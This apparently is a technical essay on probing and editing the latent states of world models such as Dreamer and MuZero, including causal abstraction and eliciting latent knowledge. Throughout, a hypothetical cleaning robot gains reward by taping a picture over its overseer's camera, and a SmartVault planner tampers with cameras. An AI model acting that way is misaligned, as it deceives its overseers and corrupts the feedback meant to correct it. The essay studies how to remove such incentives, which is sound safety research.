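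Calling a latent number "the condition of the lens" may be wrong even if the number closely follows that condition. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a model can predict: the observations that follow from any actions, the actions that follow from any observations, and the sequence that a particular agent and environment produce together. In their example, one action resets a hidden bit to a random value, another leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. Predicting the observations for every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because the number of possible beliefs about the bit keeps growing the longer it goes without a reset. A simple controller that resets the bit every few steps prevents this growth, so a finite number of states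 is enough to predict what happens under that controller.

World models usually learn from their own agent's behaviour. If a robot has always left the lens alone while cleaning, a number in its model that seems to track whether the lens is open may instead track whether the cleaning routine is under way. The recorded data can't be used to distinguish the two, just as the data in the mace example couldn't be used to separate the player's skill from the inflated ranking.

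### World models trained to keep variables apart

Some designers build the separation into the world model. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, started with a pretrained model of the Dreamer 4 type, with 350 million parameters. They kept its tokenizer frozen and converted each frame's 4,096 numbers into four groups of 1,024:

| | Relevant to reward | Irrelevant to reward |
|---|---|---|
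| Controllable by the agent | Receives the action and helps predict reward | Receives the action |
| Not controllable | Helps predict reward | Neither |

The conversion had to preserve enough information to reconstruct the tokenizer's output from all four groups and to predict the reward from the two reward-relevant groups. The researchers then fine-tuned the existing dynamics model to predict the new groups instead of the old representation.

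Jha and colleagues tested the result by planning on simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. On ten tasks from the training data, the average score rose from 0.175 to 0.199. A control model that received the same extra training without the groups scored 0.167, though on only half as many episodes per task. On six altered versions of familiar tasks, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.307. Scores improved when the background or an object changed, but fell when the layout of a maze changed. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions. These are small improvements on low scores, and they did no significance tests.

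They also tested the separation more directly by rendering the same episodes of two tasks with different backgrounds, keeping the motion and rewards identical, and measuring where the representation changed. In the two tasks, 79 and 74 per cent of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44 and 46 per cent in the corresponding half of the original representation. The training moved background information towards the intended groups, but more than a fifth of the change remained in the groups meant for reward.

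The separation is also weaker during planning than the table of groups suggests. The dynamics model can use the action when it predicts any of the four groups, and its reward head reads all four. Overwriting a reward-relevant group therefore might not stop its information from reaching the predicted reward. Jha and colleagues propose restricting these connections in future work. They did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of the agent's actions, or whether information about reward stays out of the groups meant to exclude it.

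Iso-Dream separates what the agent can control from what it cannot. Denoised MDPs use four categories, based on whether information is controllable and whether it is relevant to reward, and keep only what is both. IFactor uses all four and has a proof that they are identifiable as blocks. Its theory also shows that a good policy needs every reward-relevant variable, including those the agent cannot control. Causal-JEPA instead divides the scene into objects and hides whole objects during training, so that the model has to infer them from the others. On a block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 60.67 to 88.67 per cent.

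CausalDreamer sorts latent variables into four groups by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect reward, which would not isolate an overseer variable. The robot can control the dirt on the floor, the tape, the picture on the screen and the overseer's belief, and all of them affect its reward, so they would share the same 1,024 numbers. Holding that group fixed would remove the benefit of cleaning along with the benefit of taping, as happened when the designer held the overseer's belief fixed. Even a proof that the four groups are identifiable would not help, because the overseer's belief has to be separated from other variables in the same group.

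Groups based on interventions would come closer. Lippe and colleagues also applied their method, CITRIS, to pretrained autoencoders by learning an invertible map from the mixed representation to the separated one. CausalDreamer shows that a pretrained dynamics model can learn to work with a rearranged representation. A designer could try to combine the two, using a log of when technicians covered the lens or replayed a recording. In its experiments, CITRIS separated properties of rendered objects, such as their rotation, and the images contained everything the model had to recover. Recovering the state of a lens that the robot can see is a similar problem, but recovering the belief of an overseer it cannot see is a different one, because the robot's images do not contain that belief.

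## Finding a variable with probes and testing it by intervention

Most world models were not trained to represent the lens in its own group of coordinates, so the designer has to search the trained model's latent state for it, usually with a probe.

To find the lens, the designer collects episodes in which someone logged whether it was covered, saves the latent state $z$ at each step, and fits a linear probe $\hat y=w^\top z+b$ to the log. For numerical quantities the usual score is

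$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

calculated on data that the probe has not seen. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The designer then fits a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, to the same data. If it scores much higher, the latent state contains the variable in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of networks that solve Sudoku and mazes, found gains of up to 17.4 points from nonlinear probes, but pointed out that such a probe does not supply a single direction to intervene on.

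A high probe score means little without controls. Fitting a probe to shuffled labels shows how well a probe can score by fitting noise. A probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much information the architecture passes through without learning. A probe on the raw observation shows whether the variable was already easy to read before the model processed it.

The last step is to move the latent state along the probe's direction,

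$$z'=z+\alpha\,\hat w,\qquad \hat w=w/\lVert w\rVert,$$

and let the model continue from $z'$. If its predictions change, it uses something that lies in that direction.

### Ball, paddle and score in two Atari world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied this procedure to two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in steps. Zhang took 10,000 frames per game, read the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and fitted probes at every layer. The table gives the best layer's $R^2$ for Breakout.

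| | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for paddle and score are the least informative, because a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. The results for the ball are better evidence, since neither the pixels nor an untrained model gave a usable estimate of its position. Even so, a probe on IRIS's tokenizer already reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the transformer that predicts the future reached only 0.85. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of up to 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

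Probe results also depend on the layer and the type of probe. At one late stage of DIAMOND, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. A designer who used only linear probes there would wrongly conclude that the stage did not encode the ball's position.

Zhang then shifted the layer 5 activations of IRIS on Breakout along the probes' directions, and measured how much the predicted tokens changed using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96 for every variable. A shift along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as an equal shift along the ball's.

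Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But the test only correlated the size of each shift with the size of the change in the predictions. It didn't check whether the predictions changed correctly. For example, a model that uses the ball's position should draw the ball further to the right after a shift to the right. Larger shifts in random directions would probably also change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with them. All the variables were also visible on the screen, which makes them easier to find than an overseer's belief.

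### Reading a variable and changing it

A model can contain a variable that its reward prediction never uses. A probe may read the tape almost perfectly while the reward head relies on something else, such as the robot's position in the earlier example. Overwriting the part the probe found would then change the decoded picture but not the predicted reward.

A probe can also read a variable perfectly and point in the wrong direction for changing it. Let $m$ again be the dirt on the floor and $d$ the dust on the lens, and suppose the model has learned

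$$z_1=d+m,\qquad z_2=m.$$

The probe $z_1-z_2$ gives the dust exactly. The smallest edit that raises this reading by 1 adds ½ to $z_1$ and subtracts ½ from $z_2$. The dust goes up by 1 as intended, but the dirt goes down by ½, so the model now predicts from a cleaner floor. The correct edit adds 1 to $z_1$ and leaves $z_2$ unchanged.

In this example, the designer can find the correct edit by comparing average latent states. If a technician dusts the lens at random times, the dirt is the same on average with and without the dust, so the difference between the two averages is the effect of the dust alone.

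A cut therefore needs a stricter test than whether the predictions change. Suppose the floor is dirty, a picture of a clean room is taped over the lens, and the designer changes the latent state to "lens open". The predicted image on the overseer's screen should show the dirt, and the predicted reward should fall from 1 to 0. The predicted dirt on the floor and the robot's predicted position should stay the same. Ideally, the designer checks these predictions against a real or simulated episode in which someone removed the tape at that moment and the robot took the same actions.

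### Steering agents that play Sokoban

Some of the clearest tests of this kind come from agents without a separate world model. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards. Its hidden state has the same grid layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, so a probe can examine one square at a time. The researchers trained some probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter a square, and others to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both kinds could also predict that the event would never happen. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly.

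They then designed levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of cases when they redirected the agent and in 80.6 per cent when they redirected a box. Random vectors of similar length worked in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively, though the result for the agent's route varied widely. This control is necessary because a random vector sometimes produced the desired behaviour.

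Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, worked with a similar network and compared how well they could read a variable with how well they could steer the agent by editing it. The F1 score in the table penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. The other columns give the percentage of edits that the agent followed, first on average and then counting a success if any one of several alternatives worked.

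| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits followed, average | Edits followed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next box was slightly easier to decode with a probe than the agent's direction, but editing it had almost no effect. A designer who used probe scores alone to decide which variable to cut could easily choose the wrong one.

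Differences in the tests may explain why the figure for the agent's direction is so much lower than the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues obtained. Their levels always offered a second workable route, and they repeated part of the edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary levels, where a new direction for the agent often conflicts with the plan for the boxes. When they made simple levels with two equally good routes, the agent did follow edits to its direction. An edit to the lens that works in a few convenient rooms might similarly fail in a room where other information contradicts it.

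The size of the edit also matters. When Taufeeque and colleagues added a fixed multiple of the probe's vector, the agent began to act at random. They instead made the smallest change that brought the probe's reading up to a chosen threshold $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha-w^\top h).$$

This disturbs the network less, but it is the same kind of edit that changed the dirt along with the dust. Its effects could also be brief. On an almost empty level, the agent followed the imposed route for the four steps that the researchers kept editing, then switched to a better route.

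Some variables had their own channels, although nobody had trained the network to separate them. One channel in the last layer predicted upward moves with an F1 of 91.7, the same as a probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later identified groups of channels that carry the agent's planned path, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They also proposed a mechanism for abandoning a blocked path, in which negative activations spread backwards from a wall along the planned route. When they removed the negative activations, the agent ignored the wall. This is strong evidence because the proposed mechanism predicts this failure. But these channels hold the agent's own plans, while the lens is part of the environment. The network is also laid out like the board, which Dreamer's recurrent vector is not.

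### Probes and edits in Dreamer and related models

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, which learns to predict its own latent states without any reward, on three simple control tasks. It compared the errors of nonlinear probes with those of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. For positions, the error was at most 7 per cent of the control probe's in most conditions. For velocities, it was between 3 and 22 per cent, and it was clearly larger for models that had learned from images, since a single image doesn't show how fast something is moving.

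A model could predict poorly even when probes read its latent states accurately. The researchers compared each model's predicted sequence of latent states with the states it encoded from the observations that actually followed. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when the predicted and encoded states diverged within a few steps. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used a simulator's true state as the latent state and added noise to its transitions. The probes still scored a perfect 1, but the reward fell.

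*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) proposes a three-stage test. The first stage checks that a probe can read the variable from real encoded states. The second checks that the probe can detect the effect of a real change of action. The third, run only if both succeed, compares the effect that the model predicts with the real one. Three LeWorldModel networks trained on a simulated running robot passed the first two stages, but they predicted the effect of a brief change in the motor commands on the robot's speed five steps later less accurately than a prediction of no effect would have. The latent state as a whole moved in roughly the right direction, but the part of the movement that represented speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been.

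In that case the probes detected the real effects only weakly, with an $R^2$ between 0.13 and 0.20. Five models of another type did not fail as badly. The result is still a warning to anyone who wants to cut a path, because the planner uses the model's predictions of what its actions will do. If the model is wrong about how taping affects the lens, finding the lens in encoded states does not fix the prediction.

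For DreamerV3, Vakalis tested only the first stage. Of six places to read the latent state, only the probabilities that the encoder assigns to the possible values of $z_t$ after seeing the observation passed at every point in training. The sampled $z_t$, the recurrent state $h_t$ and the two combined did not. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, in contrast, obtained good readings, possibly because they used nonlinear probes and different tasks, while Vakalis relied mainly on linear probes. Dreamer has no observation to encode during imagination, so the encoder's probabilities do not exist then, and a designer should also test the probe on imagined states. The same applies to MuZero, whose encoded and imagined states occupied different regions in the MountainCar experiment.

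In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the latent states of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and the transformer-based world model STORM to try to correct prediction errors. Each model predicted four steps on its own, the researchers edited the next prediction once, and the model then continued for eight more steps. As a reference, they replaced the model's activation with the one it would have computed from the real observation. This improved later predictions for all three models on all three tasks, so useful edits were possible at the chosen locations.

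Edits derived from probes achieved much less. In DreamerV3, they improved later predictions by at most 0.54 percentage points, compared with between 0.92 and 1.24 for the reference. The difference between average activations, which gave the right edit in the dust example, never gained more than 0.06 points in DreamerV3. A learned edit trained directly on the resulting image gained 3.22 points on one task but made predictions slightly worse on another. Of the 90 combinations of model, task and editing method, 25 helped on the validation data but did harm on new episodes.

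They also traced how an edit persisted in DreamerV3 after they had changed the probabilities for $z_t$ and left $h_t$ alone. When they later restored $z$ to its unedited value, most of the effect remained, but when they restored $h$, it disappeared. The edited $z_t$ had entered the next recurrent state, $h_{t+1}$, which carried the change forward.

These experiments did not include Dreamer 4. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) interpreted MuZero's latent states using decoding and consistency losses similar to those de Vries and colleagues tried. A reconstruction shows what a latent state contains, but we have to change the state to find out which part the reward prediction depends on.

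### Swapping parts between two episodes

An interchange intervention doesn't require choosing how far to shift the latent state. The designer runs the model on two episodes, a base and a source, and copies the part of the latent state that supposedly represents the lens from the source into the base. The model then continues from the combined state.

In the room example, the overseer gives a reward if the floor is clean or a picture of a clean room covers the lens. Let the base be a dirty room with an open lens, so that the predicted reward is 0. Two sources test different mistakes:

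| Source | Correct reward after copying only the lens | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, open lens | 0 | The copied part also contains the floor |
| Dirty floor, covered lens | 1 | The reward head does not use the copied part |

A source with a clean floor and a covered lens would be less useful, because the reward should be 1 whether the designer copied the lens, the floor or both.

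The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps that give the right answer. If it is 100 per cent for every variable and combination of episodes, the small causal graph is a causal abstraction of the network: intervening on a node in the graph has the same effect as the corresponding intervention inside the network.

The lens may be spread over many coordinates, so the designer usually applies an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, before making the swap:

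$$z'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(z^{\text{source}})_{L},\ \phi(z^{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the group of transformed coordinates assigned to the lens. Distributed alignment search is a standard way to find $\phi$. The designer trains the map by gradient descent so that, after each swap, the network gives the answer that the causal graph predicts. The original version allowed only orthogonal linear maps, which rotate or reflect the latent space.

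### What a flexible map can do by itself

The definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction of this kind the test is almost meaningless. Under their assumptions, some invertible map aligns any network with any algorithm for the task, whatever the network computes internally. They assume that:

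1. There are at most countably many possible inputs.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the correct outputs for the task.

In an extreme case, a world model could give every recorded situation an arbitrary code and memorise the reward for each code. No part of the code would represent the lens, but a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ could still act as a lookup table that assigns each code a floor value and a lens value. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ would return a code whose memorised reward is the one the causal graph requires. Every answer would be right, but the floor and lens values would come from $\phi$ rather than from the world model.

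The merged state in the MuZero example violates the second assumption, since a clean room and a taped lens produced the same latent state, and no invertible map can separate them. The danger is greater in a model that keeps a lot of information, as Dreamer does, because a flexible map has more information to use.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They gave language models a task in which a sentence introduces two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. With a nonlinear map, the swaps gave the right answer 100 per cent of the time in untrained, randomly initialised models. The small trained models that could not do the task also aligned with the algorithm. With linear maps, alignment roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

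In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggests that the information becomes harder to manipulate there. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so their results gave no such evidence about location. A claim that a network stores a variable in a particular place can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allowed.

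### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps restores much of the test's meaning, since a rotation can't act as a lookup table. But the test then misses variables the network encodes nonlinearly, such as the ball at the late stage of DIAMOND. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have them. It connects the dispute to the question of which interventions should count as evidence that a network implements an algorithm. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory of why linear readings succeed in deep networks, based on constraints from their architecture. Neither argument guarantees that a world model such as Dreamer represents a lens linearly.

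Another reply is that the theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The map in the proof needs perfect information about the network, and the theorem does not show that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But their experiments measured accuracy on held-out examples, and random networks still passed. Holding back some episodes from the same rooms is therefore too weak a test. A designer could instead fit the map in some rooms and test it in others, with different cameras and different ways of covering the cameras.

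Earlier debates about probes suggest two more precautions. One is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the world model and count only how much better the trained model does. The other is to report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, to show how complex a map the result needed. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to set a limit on that complexity.

The designer of a cut also has an advantage over someone reverse-engineering an unknown algorithm, because the technician's log provides labels for the lens. Distributed alignment search trains the map on the network's answers after each swap, so a flexible map could learn to produce those answers itself. If the designer instead fits the map only to the log and then freezes it, they can use the predicted rewards and pictures as an independent test.

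## The overseer's beliefs as a variable in the model

A technician can log when the lens is covered, but the designer has to infer an overseer's belief from what the overseer says and does, because no instrument records it. Most of the time the belief also matches the state of the room, so a probe that appears to detect the belief may be detecting the state of the room instead.

### An overseer who is right 95 per cent of the time

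Suppose the overseer judges the room correctly in 95 per cent of the training episodes, and the designer trains a probe to predict those judgements from the latent state. A probe that reads only the floor scores 95 per cent. A probe that reads the belief with a random error of 5 per cent gets the same score. The two can be told apart only in the episodes where the overseer was wrong, because the floor probe always fails there and the belief probe is still right 95 per cent of the time. A test set of 200 episodes contains about ten such cases.

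The overseer's mistakes also need more than one cause. Suppose in training the overseer went wrong only in poor light, when a dirty floor always looked clean. A probe could then predict every training judgement from the floor and the light alone. The table shows how often three probes are right, including in a well-lit, dirty room with a picture taped over the camera lens.

| Episodes | Share of training data | Probe reads floor | Probe reads floor and light | Probe reads belief |
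|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer is right | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poor light misleads the overseer | 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Taped picture misleads the overseer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the designer mistakes the floor for the overseer's belief and holds it at "dirty". With the numbers from the original robot example and waiting as the default action, cleaning scores −0.3, taping scores 0.9 and waiting scores 0. The cut has removed the reward for cleaning but left the reward for deception. Holding the actual belief fixed also removed the reward for cleaning, but it removed the reward for taping too.

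### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem for systems that plan with a learned model, which arises when what a person would believe differs from what is true. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the planner chooses the actions with the best predicted judgement. Actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera can therefore score well.

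The predictor must have some information about the tampering, or it could not predict the footage. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra output head that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple episodes where they are sure of the answer.

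Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but if people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces them.

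Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each run inference in a Bayes net, a causal graph with probabilities attached. The direct translator maps nodes of the predictor's net to nodes of the human's net. The human simulator carries over only the actions and the footage, and runs the inference in the human's net. The simulator can therefore be right about a person's beliefs even if the predictor's net has no node for those beliefs.

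*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove two results. In its model, an answer scores 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess, and an agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to the environment. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every robustly capable agent reports what the evaluator would think. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator. The second result holds for any training strategy that doesn't favour some capable agents over others.

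Both results assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for an unlabelled latent vector, so a designer who searches such a vector faces a difficulty that the theorems don't cover.

### Using the human simulator on purpose

Christiano and colleagues treat ending up with the human simulator as the failure to avoid. But the human simulator computes what the overseer would think, and a designer who wants to cut the path through the overseer's belief needs to know that. The rest of this argument extends their work to a purpose they did not write it for.

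The change of purpose makes labels much easier to get. In the diamond problem, the hard cases are those where people have been fooled and so can't give the correct answer. But a fooled overseer can still correctly label their own belief. Someone who looks at the taped picture and says the room is clean has reported their belief accurately, even if they don't know about the tape.

The overseer's mistakes also become useful. Friedl and colleagues' first result is that learnable mistakes push a capable reporter towards the overseer's judgement, which is now what the designer wants. Their second result is now the dangerous one, because training with an overseer who is never wrong may produce a reporter that describes the floor instead.

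Christiano and colleagues discuss a way to produce such mistakes. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. The researchers wanted the operator's labels because those are more often true. A designer looking for beliefs would keep the watchers' labels too, since the episodes that expose a floor probe are those where the two sets differ. The researchers objected to the strategy because a reporter could match the operator's labels by checking the footage for every trick a human might think of, and still miss tricks beyond human understanding. Such a reporter would do badly on the watchers' labels, because it would detect tricks that the watchers missed.

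Some of the penalties considered for discouraging a human simulator could also help a designer recognise one. A human simulator depends on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. It should also keep working with a different predictor, since it needs only the footage and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describe comparing a reporter with a model already known to predict human behaviour. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a human simulator could store a description of the predictor it expects and give nonsensical answers with any other.

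A more serious limitation is that this kind of reporter is separate from the world model and infers the overseer's belief from the predicted footage. The reward head never receives the reporter's answer, so overwriting that answer doesn't change the predicted reward. The designer can cut a path inside the latent state only if the model computes the belief there, on the way to the reward.

One of Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples suggests that this information can be available early. A robber first arranges for the camera to show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, whether or not it is later stolen. Similarly, once the picture is permanently taped up in the robot's room, the overseer's belief no longer depends on what happens to the floor. A model that predicts several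 steps ahead could save computation by working out the belief at that point, though its training loss doesn't require this.

### Where the overseer's labels fail

Overseers do not report everything they believe. A button marked "clean" records the overseer's verdict, but not how confident they are in it or whether they suspect the camera has frozen. Asking about the camera may prompt the overseer to check it, which changes the belief the question was meant to measure.

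Overseers also make slips when they report their beliefs, and these slips matter more when false beliefs are rare. In 10,000 episodes, an overseer who is right 95 per cent of the time is wrong in 500. Suppose they also press the wrong button at random 3 per cent of the time. The recorded verdict then differs from the state of the floor in 485 episodes because the overseer was mistaken, and in 285 because they pressed the wrong button. This means 37 per cent of the apparent false beliefs are recording errors. The designer can reduce the problem by asking twice, or by creating more episodes in which the overseer's information is wrong.

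The robot might also influence the report without influencing the belief. If a verdict of "dirty" means that the overseer must stay late, a robot that finishes just before closing time may get verdicts of "clean" from overseers who don't believe them. A cut at the belief would not remove the incentive to finish at that time. A cut at the recorded verdict, which is far easier to log, would remove it, but cleaning also earns its reward through the verdict, so the robot would again have no reason to clean.

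### What language models represent about other people's beliefs

Much of the reinforcement learning work on modelling other minds has built the ability in deliberately. For example, ToMnet, by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, is trained to model other agents by watching their behaviour, so it is weak evidence that a planner would form such a model unprompted. Language models offer better evidence because their general training does not single out beliefs as something to represent.

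In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories about false beliefs. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The barista sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Probes on many heads could predict which milk was really in the pitcher. Probes on most heads were no better than chance at predicting what the barista believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

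They then shifted the activations along various probe directions and asked the model what the character believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts a story only if the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and edit | Character sees the change | Character misses the change | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no edit | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, direction for the character's belief | 96 | 30 | 29 |
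| Mistral, direction contrasting belief with fact | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no edit | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, direction contrasting belief with fact | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Editing along the direction used to read the character's belief barely changed Mistral's answers. The direction that did change them came from a probe trained on both perspectives at once, and it pointed towards "the character believes this and it is false". Random directions had little effect. In DeepSeek, the same kind of edit improved the answers about false beliefs but worsened the others, and the share of stories with both answers right rose by only one percentage point. That looks more like a general push towards one kind of answer than better tracking of who knows what.

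Later work found that models represent other people's beliefs less reliably than they represent the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues in which changing the prompt shifted the representations of beliefs, even when the new wording should have made no difference, but left those of the facts fairly stable. The belief representations were more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

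Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, raise a problem that matters more for a cut. They used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then used distributed alignment search, restricted to linear maps, to find a small subspace that controlled the model's answer about Anna's belief. Copying the subspace's contents from a sentence with a different colour changed the answer to that colour. But in three models, the subspace found for beliefs also controlled answers about facts, and the one found for facts also controlled answers about beliefs, with 87 to 95 per cent of their usual effect on average. The subspace held a colour but did not mark it as Anna's belief.

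A different subspace, active where the model reads the question, separated belief from fact by selecting whose colour to report. Removing it from one model reduced the accuracy of answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, while comparable removals elsewhere had almost no effect. Yet in another model, a linear probe on the colour words perfectly classified whether each word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. A designer who trusted that probe might edit a place where changing the belief also changes the fact. In a robot's world model, such an edit, meant to make the overseer believe the floor is dirty, would also make the floor dirty in the model.

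Steele and colleagues also changed which events a character had seen, and the model correctly changed the belief it attributed to the character in about 99 per cent of cases. They built their sentences from a few templates, and they describe the experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism rather than a broad benchmark.

Other researchers have looked for something closer to an overseer. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) cites several studies of evaluation awareness, meaning whether a language model represents that someone is testing it. A cut needs a different variable, the overseer's beliefs. A robot might distinguish inspected rooms from uninspected ones, perhaps because inspected rooms have a camera in the corner, without representing what the inspector has concluded.

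### From stories to latent planners

Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe what others think, but Dreamer and MuZero receive no such descriptions. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a variable for another agent's beliefs without being explicitly trained to, but they don't show that a planner will learn one.

The experimental designs transfer more easily than the findings. *CARD* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, using grid scenes with levers and gates. Each character can see up to five squares away, and a relevant event happens within the character's view in some layouts and outside it in others. The 444 scenarios are split in half, with one half for fitting probes and the other for testing them. A designer could similarly vary what the cleaning robot's overseer sees by recording one episode with the overseer's camera pointed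 at the room and repeating it with the camera pointed at a wall. If the robot's actions and the floor are the same in both episodes, a probe that reads the floor gives the same answer both times, while a probe that reads the overseer's belief should give different answers.

The language models in Steele and colleagues' experiments reread the value from the earlier text when a question called for it, instead of keeping it in a dedicated store. Dreamer 4 could similarly reread earlier frames, so the current frame's representation might contain no belief to overwrite. Dreamer receives no questions about the overseer, but the nearest equivalent is the reward head, which has to use the overseer's belief whenever the reward depends on it. A sensible search would therefore start with the parts of the latent state that the reward head depends on and work backwards.

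### Models with a named place for the human

Designers can avoid some of this searching by giving the human's beliefs a separate variable in the model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A designer who knows that they believed the ball was in the hand can interpret their approval as approval of grasping, rather than of what the hand actually did.

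In their formal model, a human judges behaviour by its features, such as whether the floor is clean. For a course of events $\xi$, of which the human observes $o$, the true return $G$ and the human's feedback $G_O$ are

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega,\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega .$$

Here $\lambda_\omega$ is the extent to which feature $\omega$ is really present, $\epsilon_\omega$ is the extent to which the overseer believes it is present, and $R_\omega$ is how much the overseer values it. With the taped lens, the floor is dirty, so $\lambda_{\text{clean}}=0$, but the overseer believes it is clean, so $\epsilon_{\text{clean}}=1$. Feedback of 1 then implies that $R_{\text{clean}}=1$. The true return from taping is 0, even though the overseer approved.

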